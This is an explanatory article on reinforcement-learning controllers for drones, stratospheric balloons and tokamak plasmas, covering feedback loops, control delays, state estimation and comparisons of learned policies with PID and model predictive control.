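# Learning agents that control physical systems in real time under human oversight

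## Control loops, learning agents and human supervisors

Automatic control is the engineering of machines that hold a course, a temperature or a speed without a person adjusting them from moment to moment. Engineers have mostly written the rules for these controllers by hand, working from equations that describe the machine. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program called the agent instead controls the machine or a simulation of it by trial and error, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to collect as much numerical reward as possible over time. The result is a policy, a function that maps the agent's observations to its actions and is now usually a neural network. People set the system's goals and, if there is time, step in when something goes wrong. The time available varies enormously between machines.

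Loon, an Alphabet company that closed in 2021, supplied internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes how a learned policy took over keeping the balloons near the people they served. Every few minutes, the policy chooses whether a balloon should go up, go down or stay at its current altitude, and the wind moves it horizontally.

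*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a 966-gram racing drone from Delft University of Technology that beat three human champions in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. Its policy sends new commands to the four motors 500 times a second.

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified so that software can fly it. In 2023, AI agents flew it in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots were on board throughout and could switch the agent off.

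### The feedback loop

A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the temperature someone has chosen, and turns the heater on or off. Then it measures again, because the room has changed. This cycle of sensing, deciding and acting is a feedback loop, and every machine discussed here uses one.

Kumar (2019), in *AAE 5620*, a set of lecture notes on flight control, divides the loop into four parts. The plant is the thing under control, here an aircraft. Sensors measure what it is doing, a controller computes a correction, and actuators (motors, rudders, valves) carry the correction out. The controller works from the error, the gap between the value someone wants, r, and the value the sensors measure, y:

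$$e(t) = r(t) - y(t)$$

A control loop does not require a computer. In 1914 the Sperry company demonstrated an autopilot near Paris in which gyroscopes sensed the aircraft's tilt and tilt errors tripped mechanical switches, which drove pneumatic servos that moved the control surfaces. During the demonstration, Lawrence Sperry stood in the cockpit with his hands above his head while his mechanic walked along the wing.

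Feedback corrects errors without anyone having to know their cause. A gust, a heavier load and a worn propeller all show up as error, and the loop corrects for all of them. But according to the *Introduction* to FBSwiki, the online companion to a standard textbook on feedback, a badly designed loop can make a stable machine unstable, and feedback carries sensor noise into the machine's motion.

The workhorse of classical feedback control is the PID controller, which computes its command u from three terms, proportional, integral and derivative:

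$$u(t) = k_p\, e(t) + k_i \int_0^t e(s)\, ds + k_d\, \frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The proportional term pushes back harder the larger the error is. On its own, it tends to leave some error uncorrected. For example, a hovering drone with an unexpectedly heavy battery would settle slightly too low, where the remaining error produces just enough extra thrust to carry the added weight. The integral term adds up past error and keeps pushing until the remaining error is gone. The derivative term reacts to how fast the error is changing, which damps the motion before it overshoots. Engineers have only three numbers to tune, and for machines that behave roughly linearly, they can use a century of theory to work out how far the loop is from instability.

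### Layers of control, and where a learned policy fits

A real aircraft has several control loops, one inside another. The top level is a mission goal, such as "stay near this town" or "fly through these gates". Guidance turns the goal into a path or a velocity. Attitude control tilts and turns the aircraft to follow the path, and the actuators at the bottom level produce the forces.

*Controller Diagrams* details this arrangement for PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones. The position loop compares the drone's position with its target and commands a velocity. The velocity loop commands an acceleration, which the software converts into a total thrust and a tilt. The attitude loop turns the tilt error into a rate of rotation, the rate loop calculates the turning force needed, and a last step divides the thrust and turning force among the motors. Human pilots depend on the lower layers too.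 Designers deliberately make many fighters unstable so that they turn more readily, and Kumar points out that nobody can fly such an aircraft without automatic feedback.

A learned policy can take over any of these layers, or several at once. In *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022) trained three kinds of policy with the same network design, the same observations and more than 600 practice trajectories. One commanded velocities and left the rest to conventional software, another commanded total thrust and rotation rates, as professional drone pilots do, and the third set the thrust of each rotor directly. Velocity commands transferred easily from simulation to a real drone but greatly reduced its agility. Direct rotor control allowed use of the drone's full ability but was the most sensitive to differences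 between the simulator and the real drone. Commanding thrust and rotation rates was the best compromise.

That finding was specific to the training methods of 2022. The Delft drone's policy replaces both guidance and the inner loops and commands the motors directly. Bahnam and colleagues argue that this allows faster flight, since conventional inner loops become unpredictable when the motors are near their limits. Separate software still estimates the drone's position for the network from camera images and motion sensors. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025) replaced PX4's whole cascade, from desired position to motor speed, with a neural network and found tracking similar to the original's. PX4 now ships such modules, though PX4's *Neural Network Control* still labels them experimental.

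The balloon's policy operates at the guidance layer. The hardware below it is simple. An electric pump forces air into the balloon to make it heavier, and a valve lets air out to make it lighter. The choice of layer probably matters to a supervisor as well as to an engineer, because a person can read and question the command "descend" but not four motor settings that last two thousandths of a second.

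### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The state is everything about the physical situation that determines what happens next. In the Delft simulator, the drone's state is 17 numbers: its position, velocity, orientation and rates of rotation, and the speeds of its four motors. The observation is the information that reaches the policy, and it can contain much less than the state. *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022), which describes a public simulator that came out of the Loon work, gives the standard example. The balloon's instruments measure the true wind only at its own altitude. For other altitudes, the policy has only a forecast, which may be wrong. This is called partial observability, meaning that the sensors do not measure everything that matters to the decision.

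An action is what the policy puts out: one of three options for the balloon, four motor commands for the drone. After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number that rates the step. Training does not aim for the best next reward, however. It aims for the best return, the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k}$$

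The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far ahead the agent effectively looks. Kaufmann and colleagues used 0.98, which gives a reward 50 steps away about 36% of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward 200 steps away less than 2%.

The value function is the return that the agent can expect on average if it starts from state s and follows its policy π from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, G_t \mid s_t = s \,\right]$$

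Many training methods estimate the value function and compare the agent's results with that estimate. If a run of actions earns more than predicted, the algorithm makes those actions more likely, and if it earns less, the algorithm makes them less likely. The trained policy runs without the estimate. Kaufmann and colleagues could therefore give their value network information that the real drone's sensors don't measure, such as the exact error in the simulated drone's mass, and leave that network out when the policy flew.

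The reward is where the designers say what they want, and it is easy to leave something out. The main term for the Delft drone pays for progress toward the center **g** of the next gate, where **p** is the drone's position at step k:

$$r_{\text{prog},k} = \lambda \min\left( \lVert \mathbf{p}_{k-1} - \mathbf{g} \rVert - \lVert \mathbf{p}_k - \mathbf{g} \rVert,\; v_{\max}\,\Delta t \right)$$

The bracket contains the distance gained in one step, and the cap v_max Δt stops the policy from earning more reward by flying faster than the designers want. Other terms penalize crashing, spinning quickly, passing a gate off-center and letting the next gate leave the camera's view. An early policy scored well on these terms by switching the motors between minimum and maximum almost constantly, and the motors overheated. Bahnam and colleagues then added a penalty for large jumps in the motor commands.

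### Planning in flight or learning beforehand

The main rival to a learned policy is model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller uses a model of the machine to plan ahead, carries out the first part of the plan, and then plans again from wherever the machine has ended up. Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, built one for the balloon. Their program advances in steps of three minutes. It drafts several rough plans, such as climbing to some randomly chosen altitude and staying there, and simulates where the forecast winds would carry the balloon under each. Taking the best draft, it makes up to 100 small improvements to minimize

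$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k\, c(\mathbf{x}_{k+1})$$

where H is the number of steps in the plan and the cost c grows with the balloon's distance from its station and with a low battery. The balloon follows the first few actions, and the program starts over with fresh measurements. Frequent replanning keeps forecast errors from piling up.

This sum looks almost exactly like the return, with costs in place of rewards. MPC optimizes during operation to find one list of actions for the present situation, while RL optimizes in advance to find a function meant to cover every situation the machine will meet.

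One of the two usual reasons for using learning is therefore that it moves heavy computation from operation to training. In flight, Candido writes, Loon's control system had only to run a single pass through a neural network. Three options every three minutes over two days make 3^960 possible sequences, too many for any search to check, though a planner like that of Pasetsky and colleagues doesn't enumerate them because it improves one plan step by step. In *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a learned drone policy took about 7 microseconds to compute a command, while a simple MPC controller took about 1,000. Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, consider computing power no longer a serious obstacle to running controllers in real time. The computational argument for learning is strongest for small processors with tight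 deadlines, such as the microcontroller that runs the Delft policy.

The other reason to use RL is that some dynamics are hard to write down, and some goals are easier to score than to turn into control rules. Air, for example, behaves in complicated ways around a drone at 100 km/h. Most learned controllers still train in a simulator, which is itself a model, but RL avoids the need for a model simple enough to plan with in real time. PID and MPC remain the standard tools in industry, and Agyei and colleagues partly attribute the slow uptake of RL to the lack of clear, quantified knowledge of what it can and cannot do.

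### A world that does not pause

Reinforcement learning became well known through video games and now also helps train chatbots. Both uses tolerate delay. A game simulator can wait for the next move, and a question to a chatbot stays the same if the answer takes another ten seconds. But a drone flying at 100 km/h travels 28 meters in a second, whether or not a new command arrives.

Mistakes also have more serious consequences than in a game, which can be restarted immediately. A drone that hits a gate may need repairs. A balloon can run out of power, sink too low or end up with the wrong internal pressure, and according to the documentation of the Balloon Learning Environment, its safety layer only partly protects against these failures.

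Real experience also accumulates slowly. Loon's policy learned from tens of millions of simulated flight hours, and a single balloon would take more than 1,100 years to fly ten million hours. Learning by trial and error needs so many attempts that Kaufmann and colleagues call training on a real drone "impractical or even impossible". They cite one of the few attempts to train without simulated data, in which a small drone hovered for six seconds and crashed.

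Often, the agent also cannot reset the physical system it controls. Training in a simulator proceeds in episodes, each from a fresh start, but a Loon balloon typically stayed up for hundreds of days, and each decision had to start from wherever the last one had left the balloon.

### Where people come in

People can have several roles in such a system. The designer chooses the reward, the simulator, the limits and the layer that the policy controls, nearly all before the machine moves. A teacher shows the agent how to do the task or corrects it while it learns. The teacher is not always human. Kaufmann and colleagues describe earlier work in which a drone policy learned acrobatics by imitating an MPC planner.

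A safety pilot rides along, watches the agent and can disengage it at any time. The X-62A program, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, had one on board "to take control if anything went awry" (DARPA, 2023). Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, stresses that the pilots could switch the agent off independently of the agent itself, and names the lack of independent control as one reason why machine learning had been off limits in such aircraft. A remote supervisor does a similar job from a distance, perhaps for many machines at once, with only the data that the link delivers.

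Engineers distinguish two kinds of human control during operation. A human in the loop must approve or supply each action, while a human on the loop watches the agent act by itself and may intervene, as the X-62A's safety pilots did. A balloon that chooses an action every three minutes could in principle have a person in the loop, although Loon's first test flight of a learned policy, over Peru in 2019, ran without human intervention. The drone cannot have a person in the loop, because a person needs roughly a fifth of a second to react to anything, and in that time the policy issues another hundred commands.

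## Acting on time: control rates, delays and missing information

The Delft drone's policy issues 500 commands a second, but each command is based on measurements that are out of date by the time they arrive, because the drone has kept moving.

### Where a control cycle loses time

The camera takes 90 pictures a second, so up to 11 milliseconds (ms) can pass before it captures a change in the scene. The onboard computer then has to find the gate in the picture, locate its corners and work out the drone's position from them. Bahnam and colleagues assumed a delay of 17 ms for images when they tested this software in simulation. The policy network must finish within its 2 ms cycle. Then the motors have to change speed, which the drone's simulator models as

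$$\dot{\omega} = \frac{\omega_c - \omega}{\tau}$$

where ω is a motor's speed, ω_c is the speed that the command calls for, and τ is 25 ms. Under this equation, a motor makes about 63% of a requested change in the first 25 ms. The command can jump from zero to full throttle in one 2 ms cycle, but the propeller gets only about 8% of the way there in that time.

These delays add up to roughly 50 ms between an event in front of the camera and a substantial response. At 100 km/h, the drone covers 5.6 cm in one 2 ms cycle and 1.4 m in 50 ms. The gate openings are 1.5 m wide, so a controller that treated a 50 ms old position as current would be off by almost the width of a gate. A higher control rate would barely help, since most of the delay comes from the camera, the image processing and the motors.

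Prediction helps much more. The drone can produce up to 7 g of thrust, but even at that limit, assuming that it kept flying straight at constant speed would give a position error of less than 10 cm after 50 ms. A controller can compensate for considerable delay this way if it has a decent estimate of how long the delay is.

A 50 ms delay is negligible for a balloon with a three-minute step. Even a ten-second delay would take up less than 6% of the step. The balloon is hard to control because the wind at other altitudes is unmeasured, and a faster computer would not help with that.

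### Deciding while the state changes

The usual mathematical model in RL is the Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the current state and action contain everything useful for predicting what comes next. The agent observes the state and chooses an action, and the environment stays in that state until the agent has chosen. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, call this turn-based interaction. Researchers have often applied the model to robots anyway, by pausing the simulator or by using a network so fast that its computing time hardly matters.

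Ramstedt and Pal instead give the agent exactly one time step to choose. While the agent computes, the machine carries out the previous action, so by the time the new action takes effect, the state has changed. The policy therefore needs the action already under way as well as the state:

$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

*TriFinger* (2020) describes an open-source robot for learning dexterity, with the same constraint built into its software. Each action begins the instant the robot takes a new observation, so the action cannot depend on that observation.

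Ramstedt and Pal measured the effect by running Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used RL algorithm, on simulated walking bodies. SAC scored lower when the simulator no longer waited for it to choose an action, even though its input now included the action under way. It had to learn by trial and error that a new action does nothing for one step. A modified algorithm with this fact built in learned faster and scored higher. In four of six tasks, it also outscored SAC running on a simulator that waited, though Ramstedt and Pal suspect that this advantage came from merging two networks into one.

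### Adding recent actions to the state

If the newest available observation is Δ steps old, the policy needs all the actions since then. Engineers give it an augmented state:

$$x_t = \big(s_{t-\Delta};\; a_{t-1},\, a_{t-2},\, \dots,\, a_{t-\Delta}\big)$$

This combines the machine's last known state with every command sent since. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) describes earlier mathematical work showing that doing so turns a delayed problem into an ordinary one, and that the best policy for the new problem is also best for the original.

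A controller that receives delayed observations can fail if it doesn't also receive its recent actions. A driver who saw the road late and forgot having just turned the wheel would turn it again. Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays*, using their simplest task and a delay of only one step. SAC did little better than chance when it received only the delayed observations, but it learned the task when it also received the recent actions.

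But this remedy makes learning harder. With a 50 ms delay and a 2 ms cycle, the Delft policy would need the past 25 commands for each of its four motors, adding 100 inputs to its present 24. The number of possible states grows much faster than the number of inputs. *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* (2025) puts the size of the augmented problem at |S||A|^Δ for |S| states, |A| actions and a delay of Δ steps, which demands far more training data. With three possible actions, as on the balloon, a delay of five steps multiplies the number of states by 243.

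Delays also make it harder to tell which action earned which reward. Ramstedt and colleagues' DCAC algorithm uses measured delays to work out which actions could have influenced a given result. With a constant delay of five steps, DCAC clearly beat SAC, although both received the same augmented state.

A list of commands contains no information about a gust of wind that arrived after the last observation. In a perfectly predictable simulator, the old state and the commands determine the current state, so a delay should not hurt performance in theory. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2025) points out that the standard walking tasks are predictable in this way, and adds 5% noise to the actions to make its tests more realistic. On a real machine, some uncertainty about the current state will remain however good the policy is, and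 it grows with the delay.

### Delays that vary

Delays can be fairly steady when a machine computes everything on board, but they vary more over a wireless link. Ramstedt and colleagues measured WiFi delays between a computer and a flying robot and found outliers as long as a second, 50 times the 20 ms step they used in their experiments.

The common solution to varying delays is to hold every action in a buffer until the longest expected delay has passed. The agent can then rely on each action taking effect after the same delay, but even actions that arrive early have to wait that long. Wikman and colleagues avoid this by having the agent send a table of actions with a row for each arrival time, which works without knowing the delay in advance. If the table arrives three steps late, a small program on the robot picks the third row and carries out its first action. If the next table gets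 lost, the program moves on to the second action in the row.

Wikman and colleagues tested this on simulated bodies, using artificial delays and WiFi delays recorded in a university library and an office. With the library delays, the new method scored about 5,600 on the humanoid, against 2,900 for the best competing method and under 300 for DCAC. It came first in 24 of 25 tests, but some of its rivals had to assume the worst-case delay. When these rivals could assume shorter delays, the new method still came first in 15 of the 25. Adapting to the delay seems to help, though by less than the first comparison suggests, and none of these tests used a physical robot.

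### Estimating what the sensors miss

A delay is a form of partial observability, since the measurement of the current state has not yet arrived. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) treats it this way. The agent maintains a belief, a probability distribution over the machine's possible current states, and updates it as late observations arrive. The same approach works for quantities that no sensor measures.

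The Delft drone does its estimating outside the policy, with a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the drone's motion from accelerometer readings, which arrive 1,000 times a second, and gyroscope readings, which arrive 2,000 times a second. When the image software produces a position and orientation **z**, the filter compares them with the values it expected and shifts its estimate:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} \leftarrow \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{K}\,\big(\mathbf{z} - h(\hat{\mathbf{x}})\big)$$

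Here h(x̂) is the expected measurement. The gain **K** is large when the image is more reliable than the prediction, and small when it is less reliable. Because images arrive late, the filter applies the correction to its estimate for the moment the camera took the picture, then uses all the later motion readings to bring that estimate up to the present. In simulations by Bahnam and colleagues, this cut the typical position error to 10.3 cm, from 28.9 cm when the filter treated each image as current.

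Good timing cannot correct an estimate based on bad sensor readings. The drone's accelerometers measure up to 16 g, and hard maneuvers combined with vibration pushed them past that limit. Their readings became wildly wrong, and the policy that won the main time trial crashed in two of four flights. The Delft team changed the filter to use accelerations calculated from a model of the drone whenever the sensor and the model disagreed strongly. The next three flights all succeeded, an encouraging result from a small sample. In another flight, electrical interference corrupted 75% of the images. The drone flew more than 25 m without a valid image, passed through one gate and hit the next.

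The alternative is to give the policy a memory and let it learn to estimate. Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025), in *SkyDreamer*, did this on the same type of drone. Their policy receives a black-and-white outline of the gates, the drone's rotation rates and its propeller speeds, but no position or velocity. It acts on the whole history of observations **o** and actions **u**:

$$\mathbf{h}_t = (\mathbf{o}_0, \mathbf{u}_0, \dots, \mathbf{o}_{t-1}, \mathbf{u}_{t-1}, \mathbf{o}_t)$$

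A second network, called a world model, compresses this history and learns to predict what will happen next. During training it must also reproduce the true position and velocity, which the simulator can supply. Engineers can then read an estimated position from the network during flight, so the system is easier to inspect than most policies that work directly from images. The system flew a real drone at up to 21 m/s. It also estimated the motors' maximum speed as the battery ran down, and the drone adjusted its path accordingly. Because the history includes past actions, a policy like this also has the information it needs to allow for delays.

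### A plasma controller with 50 microseconds to decide

A tokamak is a ring-shaped device for fusion research that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma (a hot, electrically charged gas). Stretching the plasma vertically helps it retain heat but makes it unstable, so a small drift up or down grows exponentially unless the magnets correct it. Conventional control systems use several PID controllers, often with software that works out the plasma's shape in real time.

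Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced this arrangement with one neural network on the TCV tokamak in Switzerland. The network reads magnetic sensors and coil currents and sets the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. Signal processing and logging take half of each 100-microsecond cycle, leaving 50 microseconds for the network. In the hardest case reported, the instability's growth rate exceeded 1.4 kHz. At that rate, a drift would grow almost threefold in about 0.7 milliseconds, or seven control cycles.

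The researchers dealt with timing mostly during training. At each simulated step, the policy received the observation from the step before, and the simulator added delays in the sensors and the power supplies. To meet the deadline, they used a small policy network without memory. The value network had no deadline, so it could be larger and have a memory, which let it learn how delayed effects unfold. Replacing it with a network without memory led to worse policies, even when the replacement was almost five times as large. The policy did not receive a list of its recent commands, but the measured coil currents probably gave it some of the same information, since they reflect the voltages of the preceding moments.

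On the real machine, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the network at a preset time. In the basic test, the plasma's boundary stayed within 0.75 cm of its target on average, against a goal of 2 cm, and the current in the plasma was off by 0.62 kiloamperes, against a goal of 5.

Some quantities settled slightly away from their targets, an error that the integral term of a PID controller would remove. Degrave and colleagues suggest giving the policy a memory to correct this. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead added an integral term to a learned policy in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*. They tested it in a simulation with 0.1 ms steps and a 1 ms measurement delay, based on a plasma experiment that they had not used for training. The policy alone used about a third less voltage than PID but had twice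 its error, on a measure that gives later errors more weight. With the integral term, the error fell to less than half of PID's, and the policy still used less voltage.

Xing and colleagues then let a learned policy control the real plasma's height in more than ten experiments. In the seven they analyze in detail, it was about as accurate as PID, with typical errors of 1 to 5 mm, and needed less effort from the coils. Learned control has also worked on a third machine, the DIII-D tokamak, where the policies in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reached their targets in the first experiment without further tuning. There is strong evidence that a network can meet these deadlines, but much weaker evidence that it controls a plasma more accurately than a well-tuned PID controller, at least for a simple task like keeping the plasma at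 a set height.

### Choosing what the policy commands

The deadline also depends on what the policy commands. A policy that sets motor speeds has the most control over the machine but the least time to act. Verraest and colleagues argue that commanding the motors directly also simplifies the simulator, because a motor's response is easier to model than the conventional software that would otherwise control it. But no lower-level controller keeps the drone level if the network stalls for a few cycles, and the policy itself has to handle any change in motor, propeller or weight.

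Commanding total thrust and rotation rates leaves a fast conventional control loop in place. That loop absorbs some of the differences between drones, which helps explain why Kaufmann and colleagues found this level of control a good compromise in 2022. The Delft team removed this loop to fly faster.

A policy can also choose waypoints, which are positions that conventional software then steers the aircraft to. The policy might then take a second over each decision, and it could work with quite different aircraft as long as each can reach the chosen points. A supervisor could see on a map where the drone is about to go and object before it gets there. However, this limits agility, because the drone can fly only as aggressively as that software allows. The balloon's three commands are close to this level, and a balloon loses little from the limit, but a racing drone could lose a race because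 of it.

### Large models that act without pausing

Some robots now run on large neural networks that take in camera images and written instructions. Such a network can take far longer than one control cycle to produce an output. If it produced one action at a time, the robot would have to keep stopping to wait for the next one.

Action chunking avoids this by having the network produce a whole sequence of actions at once. In asynchronous inference, the robot carries out one sequence while the network computes the next. If the network needs 200 ms and the robot takes 50 commands a second, the robot needs at least ten actions in reserve. But when the new sequence arrives, the observation it is based on is 200 ms old, and its first ten actions are out of date. The new sequence may also conflict with the old one. If the old sequence was taking the arm around the left side of a cup and the new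 one goes around the right, switching between them could produce a jerk or a collision.

Real-time action chunking, a 2025 method, fixes the actions that the robot will carry out while it computes a new sequence, and generates the rest of that sequence to follow on from them. Like the augmented state, it accounts for commands already on their way. The tables of Wikman and colleagues use a similar idea, but their later actions are mainly a reserve in case a message is late or lost. Longer sequences can cover longer delays, but the robot then responds more slowly to anything unexpected.

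Agents built on language models have the same problem when they reason at length before acting. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) notes that their training normally freezes the environment while the model reasons. That suits coding and most other computer work, where little changes in the meantime. In a real-time environment, longer reasoning may produce a better answer too late to be useful. A balloon with a three-minute step could wait a minute for a model to finish reasoning, but the Delft drone could not, since its fastest two-lap run took only 16.56 seconds.

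## A learned policy against online planning: keeping balloons in place

A balloon's controller has three minutes for each decision, which is enough time either to run a learned policy or to compute a new plan, so ballooning is a good way to compare the two approaches. Loon's learned controller outperformed the company's hand-built one in flights that began in 2019. In 2025, a planner outperformed the learned controller in simulation.

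### Steering with unmeasured winds

Winds in the stratosphere often blow in different directions at different altitudes. A balloon that has drifted east of its station can climb or sink until it reaches a wind blowing west. According to *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI* (Osprey, 2020), when the balloon is outside the target range, the controller looks for a wind that points to within a small angle of the station. Close to the station, it prefers light winds, which carry the balloon away slowly.

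Keeping a balloon in place would be fairly easy with an accurate map of the winds. But according to the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory's *RLHAB*, an open-source balloon simulator, forecasts typically contain only 5 to 10 data points for a 10 km range of altitudes, and the wind direction is occasionally wrong by as much as 180 degrees. A balloon steered by such a forecast could drift in the opposite direction from the one intended. The balloon can measure the wind at another altitude only by going there.

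A balloon must run a pump to sink, but rising takes almost no energy, according to the Balloon Learning Environment documentation. At night the pump runs on batteries, so a balloon that maneuvers too much in the evening may be hard to steer before dawn. Greaves and Castro describe how learned agents can discover the trick of sinking in the afternoon, while the solar panels drive the pump, and rising after dark.

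### The controller's inputs and rewards

*Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, 2020) describes Loon's learned controller. The deployed version, Perciatelli44, takes 1,099 numbers as input, covering the balloon's condition and the estimated wind at a fixed set of altitudes within its reach.

The wind estimates start from the forecast. A statistical method called a Gaussian process then corrects them, using the errors that the balloon has measured along its path. It assumes that forecast errors at nearby places and times resemble each other. If **e** is the list of measured errors, the predicted error at altitude l and the variance of that prediction are, in the method's standard form,

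$$\hat{e}(l) = \mathbf{k}_l^{\top}(\mathbf{K} + \sigma^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{e}, \qquad v(l) = k(l,l) - \mathbf{k}_l^{\top}(\mathbf{K} + \sigma^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}_l$$

Here **K** contains the assumed covariances between the measured errors, **k**_l contains those between each measured error and the error at altitude l, and σ² allows for noise in the measurements. If the forecast for the balloon's altitude is 5 m/s and the instruments measure 8 m/s, the estimate for 100 m higher rises by almost 3 m/s. The estimate for 3 km higher hardly changes, and its variance stays large. The policy receives the uncertainty along with the wind, so it can learn to treat a promising but uncertain wind differently from one that the balloon has just left.

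Training required wind data at every altitude, but nobody has measured most of those winds. Osprey explains that Bellemare and colleagues added random noise to a historical record of global winds, a form of domain randomization, so that the policy trained on many plausible versions of the same weather.

The main reward depends only on the distance Δ from the station. Schuler, Kiselev and colleagues (2025), in *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

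$$r_{\text{dist}}(\Delta) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta < \rho \\ c\; 2^{-(\Delta - \rho)/h} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with ρ = 50 km. The constant c sets how far the reward drops at the edge of the circle, and beyond the edge it halves with every additional h kilometers. A lost balloon therefore still earns a little more for coming closer. Inside the circle, the reward is the same 49 km out as at the center, so the policy has no reason to spend power on reaching the center. A further term discourages risky use of the battery.

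Loon also put a safety layer around the network. In the Balloon Learning Environment, this layer stops the pump from forcing air into the balloon when the battery falls below 2.5% of its capacity. Until the battery recharges above 5%, the balloon can rise but not sink.

### Learning a range of outcomes

Loon trained the policy with a form of Q-learning. The Q-function gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. It satisfies

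$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \,\right]$$

where s′ is the next state. In deep Q-learning (DQN), a neural network estimates Q, and after each simulated step the training algorithm moves the estimate toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The policy then simply picks the action with the highest Q.

A single average leaves out a lot when the winds are uncertain. Sinking might take the balloon into a wind that keeps it in range all night, or into one that carries it off for a day. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, therefore changed DQN to estimate the whole distribution of returns. Their method, QR-DQN, represents the distribution by N quantiles θ₁ to θ_N, at the levels

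$$\tau_i = \frac{2i-1}{2N}$$

The quantile at level 0.9, for example, is the return that 90% of outcomes fall below. For each simulated step, the algorithm first finds the next action a* with the highest average over its quantiles. It uses that action's quantiles to build N targets:

$$y_j = r + \gamma\, \theta_j(s', a^*)$$

Then it compares every target with every current estimate and reduces the loss

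$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \big|\tau_i - \mathbf{1}\{y_j < \theta_i\}\big| \; L_\kappa(y_j - \theta_i)$$

The indicator **1** equals 1 if the target lies below the estimate and 0 otherwise. L_κ is the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones, so a few extreme outcomes don't dominate training. For the quantile at level 0.9, the loss has a weight of 0.9 when the estimate is too low and 0.1 when it is too high, which pushes the estimate up until roughly 90% of the targets lie below it.

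Perciatelli44 estimates the spread of outcomes for each of its three actions with 51 quantiles, so each training step corrects 51 estimates for the chosen action instead of one. The policy still chooses the action with the best average, so estimating the spread does not make it cautious. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) reports that the network has seven hidden layers of 600 units, which works out to about 2.9 million weights, and that training in Loon's own simulator took 40 days.

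### Flights over Peru and the Pacific

Loon tested its learned controllers against StationSeeker, a controller that engineers had refined over many years. StationSeeker combined hand-written control rules with some machine learning, including Gaussian processes. In July 2019, Loon flew one balloon with an early learned controller over Peru and another nearby with StationSeeker. Candido reports that the learned controller kept its balloon closer to a ground device for measuring phone service throughout the test, and on a smoother path. Because the test used only one balloon per controller, the difference could have been due to luck.

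Loon then ran a longer experiment, lasting 39 days, at a spot over the equatorial Pacific. Perciatelli44 steered balloons for a total of nearly 3,000 flight hours, with about three in the air at any time. It kept them within 50 km of the target more often than StationSeeker did. StationSeeker tended to rush toward the target, fly past it and turn back. Perciatelli44 approached more slowly and drifted within the circle, as expected from a reward that is constant within 50 km of the target. Greaves and Castro show the same contrast in simulation, where StationSeeker heads for the center and the wind pushes the balloon out, while Perciatelli44 keeps it in range longer by staying near the edge.

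According to averages that the trade outlet AI Business quotes from Bellemare and colleagues' paper, the learned controller stayed within 50 km of its target 55.1% of the time and StationSeeker 40.5%, a difference of 3.5 hours a day. These averages are probably not from the Pacific flights, since Candido writes that StationSeeker was known to perform "superbly" there. Candido also writes that the learned controller used less power, whereas Osprey describes the two systems' power use as similar. On either account, the extra time in range did not come from running the pump more.

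Osprey cautions that equatorial winds are unusually favorable. To stay in place, a balloon needs opposing winds within the altitudes it can reach, here 15 to 20 km. According to Osprey, such conditions last for months at a time only near the equator. Disturbances from higher latitudes also reached the tropics during the flights and probably helped. *Distributed Area Coverage with High Altitude Balloons Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes somewhat better prospects elsewhere, with favorable winds at mid-latitudes in summer. Good winds help any competent controller, so Osprey's caution weakens the absolute figures more than the ranking of controllers.

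A learned policy may also perform poorly outside the region it was trained for. Schuler and colleagues found that policies trained on winds from one region, such as the southwestern United States, did much worse in another, such as the equator, than policies trained on local winds.

### A planner in the same simulator

Pasetsky and colleagues objected that researchers had mostly compared learned balloon controllers with simple hand-written rules and dismissed planning as impractical. They tested their MPC planner against Perciatelli44 in the Balloon Learning Environment, using 10,000 simulated two-day flights. Both controllers faced the same winds and starting conditions. The planner planned 12 hours ahead and replanned every 72 minutes.

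| Average result | MPC planner | Perciatelli44 |
|---|---|---|
| Time within 50 km | 39.4% | 31.8% |
| Power-safety violations per flight | 8.7 | 22.1 |
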